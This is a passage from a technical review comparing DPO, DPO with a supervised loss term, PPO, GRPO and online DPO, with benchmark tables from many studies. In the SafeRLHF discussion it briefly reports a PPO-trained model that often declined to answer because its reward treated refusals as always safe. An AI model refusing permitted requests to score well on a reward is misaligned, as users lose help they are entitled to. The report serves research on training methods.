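Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, used the combined loss as a baseline for their own method. They trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and tried five coefficients: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They stopped at 0.5 because that made the supervised term about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, which implies an NLL of about 1.4 before weighting. A whole response would have a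 far larger NLL, so they must have averaged it per token, even though their formula shows the sum.

The best coefficient was 0.03:

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO+NLL, coefficient 0.03 | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The supervised term barely changed agreement, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is unsurprising, since training on the chosen response can also raise the probability of the rejected one.

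The gain of 1.8 points in the length-controlled win rate is probably an overestimate. Yuan and colleagues chose the coefficient by its score on AlpacaEval 2 and then reported that same score, so the best of five runs was selected partly for luck. Sampling error on 805 instructions can reach 1.5 points when the win rate is near 25%. The raw win rate did not change. When the length-controlled win rate rises and the raw win rate doesn't, the answers have usually become shorter, though the paper gives no lengths for this comparison.

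HyPO, their own method, changes DPO only for pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. On such a pair, the DPO gradient can shrink while the policy still ranks the rejected response higher. HyPO keeps the gradient larger by treating the reference model as if it gave both responses the same probability. With this model and dataset, HyPO gained 4.5 points over DPO, compared with 1.8 from adding the supervised term to make the chosen response more probable.

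The same paper includes results for CPO, which has a supervised term but no reference model. CPO's length-controlled win rate was lower than DPO's for all four starting models, by 0.2 to 9.5 points. On Arena-Hard, CPO beat DPO for one of the four, with 21.0% to DPO's 15.4%. Because CPO also lacks the reference model, these results do not isolate the effect of the supervised term, but they suggest that the term is a poor replacement for the reference model.

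Yuan and colleagues also measured how ordinary DPO on chat data affects performance in mathematics. GSM8K scores changed by between −3.1 and +4.4 points, depending on the starting model. Liu and colleagues gained 4.6 points on GSM8K by adding the supervised term, which is about as large as the changes that DPO alone can cause. This is another reason to repeat their experiment on more than one model.

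### Comparing the coefficients

An alpha of 1 for mathematics and one of 0.03 for chat look very different, but much of the difference comes from beta. What matters for the direction of training is the supervised weight relative to the DPO weight. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, the two weights compare as follows at the start of training:

| Experiment | Beta | Coefficient on per-token NLL | Supervised weight ÷ DPO weight |
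|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Yuan and colleagues, chat | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics and coding tests | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

Two of the beta values are inferred. Yuan and colleagues give a beta of 0.01 for a run with the same agreement rate as their DPO baseline, which suggests that the baseline used 0.01 too. Liu and colleagues' appendix again lists the value 0.5 under the name "eta", which presumably means beta.

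On these figures, Pang and colleagues' supervised term was about three times as strong relative to DPO as Yuan and colleagues', although its alpha was about thirty times as large. An alpha of 1 with a beta of 0.1 gives the term the same relative strength as an alpha of 0.1 with a beta of 0.01. Yuan and colleagues tried the second setting but preferred an alpha of 0.03. A developer who changes beta should therefore reconsider alpha too, because raising beta tenfold without changing alpha makes the supervised term ten times weaker relative to DPO at the start of training.

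### When the term helped

The clearest gains came when a model trained on its own solutions and the chosen ones were selected by checking their answers. The term also helped in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, which fits this pattern because the models trained on their own responses, and only refusals were acceptable.

With ready-made pairs, the results are weaker and less consistent. Adding the supervised term raised AlpacaEval scores by at most a point or two, except for the raw win rate of Liu and colleagues' Mistral model. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues' Gemma model improved on GSM8K, but the small model in *Rethinking DPO* did not.

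These experiments cannot show whether the source of the pairs or the type of task matters more, because the two changed together. To find out, someone would have to train the same model on the same maths problems, once with its own solutions and once with another model's, and compare DPO with the combined loss each time.

Developers' decisions to use or omit the supervised term do not show how much it helps. The MPO recipe in Hugging Face's documentation gives the supervised loss more weight than the DPO loss, while the released Zephyr models were trained with DPO without the added term. Developers choose such settings along with the data, the starting model and the learning rate, so a good final model is little evidence for any one of these choices. Measuring the term's contribution requires repeating the run without it.

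Pang and colleagues' results suggest a simple test. In all three of their datasets, adding the term improved on DPO by roughly as much as supervised training on the chosen solutions had improved the starting model. If this holds more widely, a developer can fine-tune on the chosen responses alone and measure the change. A large improvement would be a reason to add the term. If the model does not improve, it probably has little left to learn from the chosen responses, and the term would be worth adding only if it prevented harmful displacement. The pattern comes from three datasets and a single model, however, so the test can help a developer decide what to try first but cannot replace trying both losses.

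## DPO and reinforcement learning compared head to head

A developer with a set of preference pairs can train on them with DPO, with or without the supervised term, or fit a reward model and use reinforcement learning. DPO did better in the first experiments comparing the two, in 2023. Carefully tuned PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did better in two studies in 2024, and the results from 2026 are mixed.

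### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using GPT-2 Large. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each method optimised the RLHF objective. They did 22 training runs across all methods, using four KL targets for PPO and four values of beta for DPO. Every 100 steps they recorded the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

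DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, including when PPO received the true reward, the classifier's score, directly. For that reward, no policy can beat the reweighted reference model at the same divergence, and PPO can approach that optimum. These PPO runs therefore fell short of what the method can reach, although the researchers had normalised the rewards and tuned the settings. The experiment is good evidence that DPO is easier to optimise, at least on a simple task with error-free labels.

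The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures PPO's win rate fell much further than DPO's and could drop to the level of the original GPT-J. The researchers hardly tuned DPO's beta, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

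They also had 272 people compare the two models' summaries directly, and these people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. If the two were equally good and the judgements independent, a result this uneven would occur about one time in a hundred. On the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary 54% of the time when told to look for a concise summary, but only 47% when asked simply which was better. The researchers had noticed that the simple prompt made GPT-4 favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the prompt that mentioned concision for their main results.

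The two summarisers then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%.

The dialogue experiment is the weak point because it does not compare DPO with a working PPO model. The researchers used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues but did not train a PPO model for comparison. They tried a public one and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well as this or better, which is a respectable result, since picking the best of 128 responses takes far too much computation for everyday use.

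### Tuned PPO on dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues asked whether PPO did poorly in academic comparisons because of how researchers ran it. They credit three implementation details with improving it:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch, so that the size of an update depends less on the scale of the rewards.
- A large batch, 512 responses instead of 64, makes each update less noisy.
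- A moving reference model follows the policy slowly, as an exponential moving average of its parameters, so the KL penalty does not hold the policy close to its starting point.

For dialogue, Llama 2 7B was trained on Anthropic's preference data, and a reward model not used in training scored the answers. The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Basic PPO, without the three details, scored 0.706, so the details explain little of PPO's lead. The choice of beta doesn't explain it either. Across the three values tested, DPO scored between 0.597 and 0.611, and PPO between 0.629 and 0.720.

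The judges' verdicts were closer than these scores suggest. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie when its two verdicts disagreed. Against the chosen responses in the dataset, DPO won 55 and lost 24, while PPO won 57 and lost 22. In the direct comparison, PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven among the 72 decided cases would occur about one time in five. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%. The evidence favours PPO, but the reward score probably exaggerates its lead, because the second reward model may give high scores to the same kinds of answers as the one used to train PPO.

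The safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their main results give PPO a safety rate of 99.5% and DPO 95.8%, with PPO's answers also more helpful. But DPO had trained on a filtered set of pairs and PPO on the full set. Their appendix allows a fairer comparison (helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to a publicly released model):

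| Training pairs | Safe, DPO | Safe, PPO | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | 99.5% | −1.62 | 1.69 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 92.6% | 2.46 | 5.88 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | 94.9% | −2.86 | −8.04 |

PPO leads on both measures in the first two rows, and DPO leads in the third. In the third row, every remaining pair has one safe and one unsafe response, so the labels depend only on safety. The PPO model often declined to answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to refusals always being safe. PPO was better at optimising its reward, which made its results worse when the reward left out helpfulness.

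Even this comparison isn't exact, because the DPO model had extra fine-tuning on safe responses and the model behind the first PPO figure did not. With that step, PPO's helpfulness rose to 4.47 and its safety rate stayed almost the same. DPO depended on this step much more, since its safety rate was only 55.4% without it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the model would write.

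### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied one ingredient of preference training at a time. They started from Tulu 2 13B and used 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, using the same labelled pairs. The average scores were:

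| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues (human labels) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The starting model scored 56.8. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, which the researchers report as statistically significant. But switching from the worst dataset to the best raised either method's score by 6.3 points. A developer using DPO on UltraFeedback would get a better model than one using PPO on any of the other four datasets.

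PPO's advantage over DPO also varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. Training on that data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points below DPO in safety. This suggests that PPO limits the damage from bad data more than it improves safety in general, though the evidence for that comes from one dataset.

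PPO-trained models also produced step-by-step reasoning more often on maths problems, even without examples of it in the prompt. Ivison and colleagues suggest this may explain the gain in reasoning.

PPO can also use a reward model larger than the policy, whereas DPO's implicit reward comes from the policy itself. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. When they used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, the larger one improved the starting model by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. After PPO training, the larger reward model led by only 0.6 points, with an average of 62.8 against 62.2. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A reward model trained on a broader mixture of data did much better on a benchmark for reward models but produced a slightly worse policy, which averaged 61.6.

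The last factor was the set of prompts that the policy answers during PPO. These need no labels, so a developer can choose them to suit the intended use. With the large reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 46% before preference training to 62%. Adding maths and coding prompts to a general set did not raise the overall average. Tailoring the prompts therefore seems to help only when the developer has a narrow target and knows it in advance.

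Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the study with Llama 3 8B, using the same settings. The average was 61.3 before preference training, 64.1 with DPO, 64.9 with PPO and a reward model of the same size, and 65.8 with PPO and the 70-billion-parameter reward model. About half of PPO's 1.7-point lead came from the larger reward model. They write at one point that DPO did better than PPO here, but their results table shows PPO ahead. With the mixed prompts, PPO's average dropped to 58.9, below the starting model, mainly because its reasoning score fell sharply.

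### New domains in 2026

A later study used stronger models and included a second reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes it as using their average reward as the baseline for each response's advantage. GRPO therefore doesn't need PPO's value function.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B in one domain and tested them in another. One of their tests repeats the move from Reddit posts to news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one. These are the win rates for Llama when both fine-tuning and preference training used Reddit data only:

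| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO specialise too much in the training domain, because DPO's win rate falls by 32 points from Reddit posts to news articles, while GRPO's falls by only 4. The results on news articles support a more favourable view of DPO, since all three methods end within two points of one another and far above the fine-tuned model. DPO has the largest drop because it did so much better on Reddit posts. Based on these figures, a developer who cared about both kinds of text would choose DPO.

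There is also reason to doubt that the PPO result is typical. PPO lowered the model's score on the task it was trained on from 59.6% to 44.3%, and the researchers attribute part of this drop to PPO's known instability. In 2023 DPO led PPO by ten points on news articles, whereas here it trails by 1.6 points.

Their second test moved from engineering questions to cooking questions. With most methods, Llama won about 60% of comparisons on the cooking questions, about the same as the untrained model (61.4%), so this test cannot distinguish DPO from reinforcement learning. In the third test, they trained models on safety preferences about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence. Llama trained using GRPO, with a reward model fitted only to the cybercrime data, gave 43.9% safe responses on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. Sampling more responses during reinforcement learning teaches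 a model little about safety if the reward model has not learned to recognise safe responses.

All the methods except PPO did far better when a larger model supplied the preferred responses for the new domain. More than 95% of Llama's responses about violence were then safe with either DPO or GRPO. Supervised training on the larger model's responses brought OLMo to 95.6%, but adding DPO lowered this to 63.1%. The drop resembles the result of the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which DPO made two models comply more often, though safety scores alone cannot show that likelihood displacement caused the drop. ORPO, which includes a supervised loss, kept OLMo above 95%, but so did KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples and has no such loss. The supervised term is therefore not the only way to avoid the problem.

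Win rates also don't measure how varied a model's outputs are. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each text from Llama and measured how much their meanings differed. When the larger model had supplied the preferred summaries, DPO and the other offline methods scored 0.07 to 0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. Many of the DPO model's summaries opened with the same phrase whatever the article was about. This lack of variety matters mainly for tools that offer several alternative summaries.

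### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct. Reinforcement learning can use that check as its reward, without a Bradley-Terry model or a reward model fitted to people's choices. Unless the check has gaps, it cannot overrate a wrong answer as a reward model can. So if reinforcement learning beats DPO under these conditions, that does not show that it learns better from preferences.

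Xu and colleagues' coding results belong here. On APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels, PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed all the test cases and 0 otherwise. DPO trained on pairs of programs that the tests had labelled, most of them written by the starting model. The table gives the percentage of problems that Code Llama 34B solved with at least one of five attempts:

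| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batch | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

The three details that hardly mattered in dialogue decided the outcome in code generation. PPO without them made the model much worse and lost to DPO by a wide margin, while PPO with all three beat both DPO and the starting model. Model size also mattered. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even full PPO (29.4% on introductory problems) did not improve on supervised fine-tuning (30.0%), though it beat DPO (20.9%).

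Xu and colleagues also trained DPO on the correct and incorrect programs supplied with CodeContest, a harder dataset. After one pass, the model solved no problems and wrote meaningless fragments of code. PPO solved 22.4%, compared with 15.2% for the fine-tuned model. The collapse looks like a severe case of the problem that the supervised term is meant to prevent, but Xu and colleagues did not test the combined loss. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, adding the term turned a weak DPO result in mathematics into a strong one. The CodeContest result is therefore stronger evidence against using plain DPO for such tasks than against every method that trains on fixed pairs.

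Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on GSM8K using Qwen 2.5 models and shared code. DPO trained on pairs of the model's own solutions, supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's correct solutions, and GRPO generated new solutions during training. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO reached 34.0% accuracy and GRPO 32.5%. At 1.5 billion, GRPO reached 58.0%, supervised fine-tuning 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. Scores varied by only about 0.6 points between three training runs with different random seeds, so this variation does not explain GRPO's lead at the larger size in this setting.

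That lead did not carry over to other tests. On MATH, the same GRPO model scored 26.6% and the DPO model 26.5%. On three tests of general reasoning, the GRPO model averaged 59.5% and the DPO model 59.2%. Part of the GSM8K advantage may come from giving answers in the format the scoring software expects, which Li found to affect scores strongly at larger sizes.

The version of GRPO mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO. The 58.0% came from a version that computes its loss token by token. A version that works with whole responses reached 39.6%, and a third scored 5.2% after its training broke down, both below DPO. Li ran reinforcement learning only at the two smallest sizes. The ranking of the offline methods changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the result at 1.5 billion may not hold for larger models.

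Li also trained 20 losses from the DPO family at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. ORPO (53.9%) and DPOP (53.6%) scored highest, against 49.8% for plain DPO. ORPO and DPOP are both designed to keep the chosen response probable. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li concludes that none of the variants is significantly better than DPO. But with five runs per method and a strict threshold, even a four-point lead is not significant, so this result is weak evidence that the choice of loss does not matter.

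### Tuning, judges and compute

A simple check on these comparisons is whether each method improved the model it started from. The public PPO dialogue model of 2023 did not beat the base Pythia model, PPO lowered Llama's score on Reddit posts in 2026, and basic PPO halved Code Llama's score on introductory problems. DPO reduced the score on CodeContest to zero. These results show how easily a method can go wrong, which matters to a developer with little time for tuning, but they cannot show which method is better when both work.

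Researchers rarely put equal effort into both methods. Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO, but they also tuned PPO for the sentiment task. Xu and colleagues set out to improve PPO. On code, they trained it for up to 16 passes and kept the best checkpoint. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate and searched mainly over batch sizes, and they stopped after one pass on code because even that made the model worse. Ivison and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison on preferences, and they found the smallest difference between the methods.

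The choice of judge can affect a comparison by as much as a few points. In the 2023 summarisation test, changing GPT-4's instructions reversed the winner. In Ivison and colleagues' study, PPO models beat DPO models by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge, but by only 0.1 in instruction following as a whole. That category also includes an older AlpacaEval, on which PPO also tended to do better, and IFEval, whose instructions software can check. PPO must therefore have lost by about three points or more on IFEval, so a study that reported only one of these benchmarks could have favoured either method, depending on which it chose.

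Reinforcement learning also used more compute. According to Li, GRPO used 46 times as much as the best offline methods at half a billion parameters, without beating them. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same labelled pairs, but PPO also generated new responses throughout training and scored them, in some runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Neither study gave DPO the same amount of compute, which a developer could use for a larger policy, more pairs or a wider search over beta. PPO's 0.7-point lead therefore combines the effects of the different algorithm and the extra compute.

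## How much of the difference comes from fresh samples

Most comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning change both the loss and whether the training responses come from the current policy. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), for example, compares offline DPO with online GRPO on a task whose output must follow a set format. GRPO followed the format every time, even without a KL penalty, whereas DPO became unreliable when the KL penalty was weak. But the GRPO policy also received a reward of −1 for every format error, so the difference could have come from the loss, the fresh samples or this format penalty.

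The DPO loss works on preference pairs from any source, so researchers can keep the loss and change only the sampling. In the most direct test, using fresh samples closed most or all of the gap between offline DPO and reinforcement learning.

### Online, semi-online and iterative DPO

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes online DPO as a loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
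2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Take the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
4. Update the policy with the ordinary DPO loss on these pairs.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

A language model can take the place of the reward model. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have the policy write two responses and a language model choose the better one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that human feedback at every step would cost too much and that the same loop works with IPO's loss. Guo and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred their method to both offline training and RLHF. However, a judge that never saw the original preference data adds its own knowledge, so such a comparison can change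 label quality as well as sample freshness.

Iterative DPO refreshes the data less often. The policy trains on a whole set of pairs, then generates responses for the next set, as in the four rounds that Pang and colleagues ran.

Using fresh pairs makes DPO less simple. The policy has to generate text during training, and something has to label it. The developer also can't compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training starts, because the pairs don't exist yet. But online DPO still needs no value function, and each update still uses a single classification loss.

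### The same loss with fresher pairs

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places offline and online training at opposite ends of a scale, defined by the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Online DPO refreshes this model after every update, semi-online DPO refreshes it every 5, 10 or 100 updates, and offline DPO never refreshes it.

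They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on maths problems and on chat prompts. For maths, software checked the final answers, and each pair combined a randomly picked correct solution with an incorrect one. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. Even the offline runs used the starting model's own responses, so they had no disadvantage from another model's writing style. The scores are percentages, and GPT-4o judged the chat answers:

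| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline DPO trailed GRPO by 4.4 points. Sampling online with the same DPO loss added 5.0 points, enough to close the gap. It also closed the whole gap on NuminaMath and AlpacaEval, and 12 of the 16 points on Arena-Hard. GRPO's remaining lead on Arena-Hard depends on the judge, since online DPO led 60.1 to 55.0 when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge.

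In maths, refreshing the pairs every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as refreshing them after every update. Less frequent refreshes let separate machines generate many batches of responses in parallel. In chat, refreshing every 100 updates made training unstable, which is less surprising given that 32 updates already covered all 1,000 prompts.

The supervised term brought no benefit in the online and semi-online maths runs. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen responses lost little probability in these runs, so the term had little to correct. Pang and colleagues used fixed pairs, most of them also written by the model itself, and their chosen GSM8K solutions did lose probability under plain DPO. Frequently refreshing the samples may therefore help keep up the probability of chosen responses, as the supervised term does in offline training, though the two experiments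 used different models and settings.

The comparison is limited to one starting model, and the reported errors for maths come from sampling many answers, not from repeating the training. Some runs updated the reference model at each refresh, so they changed more than the sampling. When the researchers kept the reference model fixed in online maths training, the answers became very short and the reward fell. DPO training diverged suddenly in many runs until the researchers raised a stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser.

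Fresh samples also improve the policy only on what the reward measures. Online DPO on chat prompts lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math prompts together raised it to 57.3% and kept the gains in chat.

### Explanations that failed

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) investigated why fresh samples help. Online and offline training both used the IPO loss. A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human annotators, labelling four public datasets and later judging the results. Offline training used these labelled pairs directly, while online training used a smaller preference model fitted to the same pairs.

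Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The online runs used one configuration, while the offline runs came from a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, so poor offline tuning is an unlikely cause of the difference. However, the comparison did not equalise compute, and most of the policies had only 770 million parameters.

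They then tested whether online training works better because it sees a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. The new policy was hardly better than one from ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on the pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, so the order must matter. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that slightly stale pairs work well.

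Training offline on better responses did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with a fully trained online policy and labelled the pairs with the large preference model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model or close to it worked better, even though the responses were of lower quality.

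Offline policies wrote worse answers than online policies, even though they were better at telling good responses from bad ones. They ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly. This is another reason to distrust the accuracy figure in DPO's training logs. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap in answer quality only slowly.

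When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winning response alone, online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but the shuffled pairs now worked about as well as the online run. Stale pairs thus seem to do more harm under a loss that also lowers the probability of the losing response. This gives some support for a supervised term in offline training, though Tang and colleagues did not test the two losses together and warn against imitating the winning response when both responses are poor.

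### Coverage and the KL penalty

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that the important difference is that RLHF applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy generates, whereas DPO applies it only to the responses in the data.

Their theory compares two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires that no policy can raise any response's probability above the reference model's by more than a factor C. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

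C × √ε

DPO needs the global C, while RLHF needs only the local one, provided its reward model's scores are bounded. The global C is enormous for a language model. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 10⁻²⁹, a policy that always writes that response raises the response's probability by a factor of 10²⁹.

In a version of the three-answer example, a small error in the implicit rewards can move most of the probability to a answer the reference model never gives. Suppose that answer is answer 3, and DPO's implicit rewards for answers 1 and 2 are each 0.1 too low. With beta at 0.1, the policy gives answers 1 and 2 only e⁻¹, or 37%, of their ideal probabilities. The remaining 63% of the probability goes to answer 3. Xu and colleagues' counterexample requires unanimous annotators and this one doesn't, but both require an answer with a reference probability of zero.

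The local condition is weaker but not always easy to meet. With scores between −1 and 1 and beta at 0.1, the theorem allows a KL divergence of up to 20. A policy within that distance could give half its probability to a response that the reference model almost never writes, making it about 10¹⁷ times as likely as under the reference model. The theory explains how DPO can fail where RLHF doesn't, but its bounds are little help in estimating the size of the difference in practice.

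If Song and colleagues are right, a KL penalty on fresh samples should help even if the samples are unlabelled. They tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name. HyPO trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed from the policy's own responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for Pythia 1.4B and from 44.4% to 50.5% for Pythia 2.8B. The larger model's KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO after length correction. These gains support the coverage argument, but HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below those that another study reported for PPO.

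### Whether judging is easier to learn than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why a reward model helps at all, since one fitted to the preference pairs cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. It proves that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions.

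Their experiments still showed a gap between online and offline DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same DPO loss, settings and preference data throughout. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to that data, used it to rank 25 new summaries of each post, and paired the best with the worst. They generated the new pairs all at once, so this is closer to iterative DPO than to sampling at every update. Online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points above offline DPO's, with little change when they used less preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

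Swamy and colleagues argue that online training does better because recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a rule for recognising one from fewer examples. Online training then searches only among policies that are best according to that rule, while offline DPO has to learn the more complex behaviour directly from the pairs. In support of this, separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good as one the policy's size at picking the best of several summaries.

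The explanation predicts that the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much easier. Online DPO then gained only about one point over offline DPO.
- They scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written summary, which makes judging harder because the judge would have to know that summary. Online DPO gained nothing, although more offline training still raised the score slightly.

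Both results match the prediction, but neither rules out other explanations. A fixed dataset can cover far more of the plausible two-word summaries than the long ones, so a smaller gap for two-word summaries also follows from the coverage argument. In the overlap test, a reward model that has to predict the human-written summary gives poor labels, which would make fresh samples less useful under any theory.

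Swamy and colleagues reject the KL penalty as the whole explanation, partly because their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This argument is weaker than it looks, because online DPO applies the same formula to responses the policy itself has written, and Song and colleagues say offline DPO does not control the KL divergence on those responses.

The two explanations can both be right. HyPO's gain of four to six points on summaries came from unlabelled samples, so a better judge cannot explain it. Swamy and colleagues' gain of 10 to 12 points on the same kind of task came from labelled samples. The studies used different judges and settings, so one gain cannot be subtracted from the other, but the figures suggest that the penalty accounts for only part of the benefit. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs, software checked every new solution, so fresh samples supplied new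 information about what is correct. That gain can be explained without a theory about which skill is easier to learn.

### The quality of the chosen responses

With fresh pairs, the chosen responses also get better as the policy improves. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. DPO's results consistently improved when they improved the chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed, but changed little when they varied only the rejected ones.

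They derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions. Its probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × ( π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x) )^(1/beta)

The result holds even if preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the policy copies the distribution of chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that DPO is unlikely to produce responses much better than the chosen ones.

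That conclusion is too strong for a small beta. Suppose response A makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones, response B makes up the rest, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 99.97%. If A is the better response, the policy's responses are better on average than the chosen ones. Training still doesn't directly push the policy towards a better response that never appears in the data.

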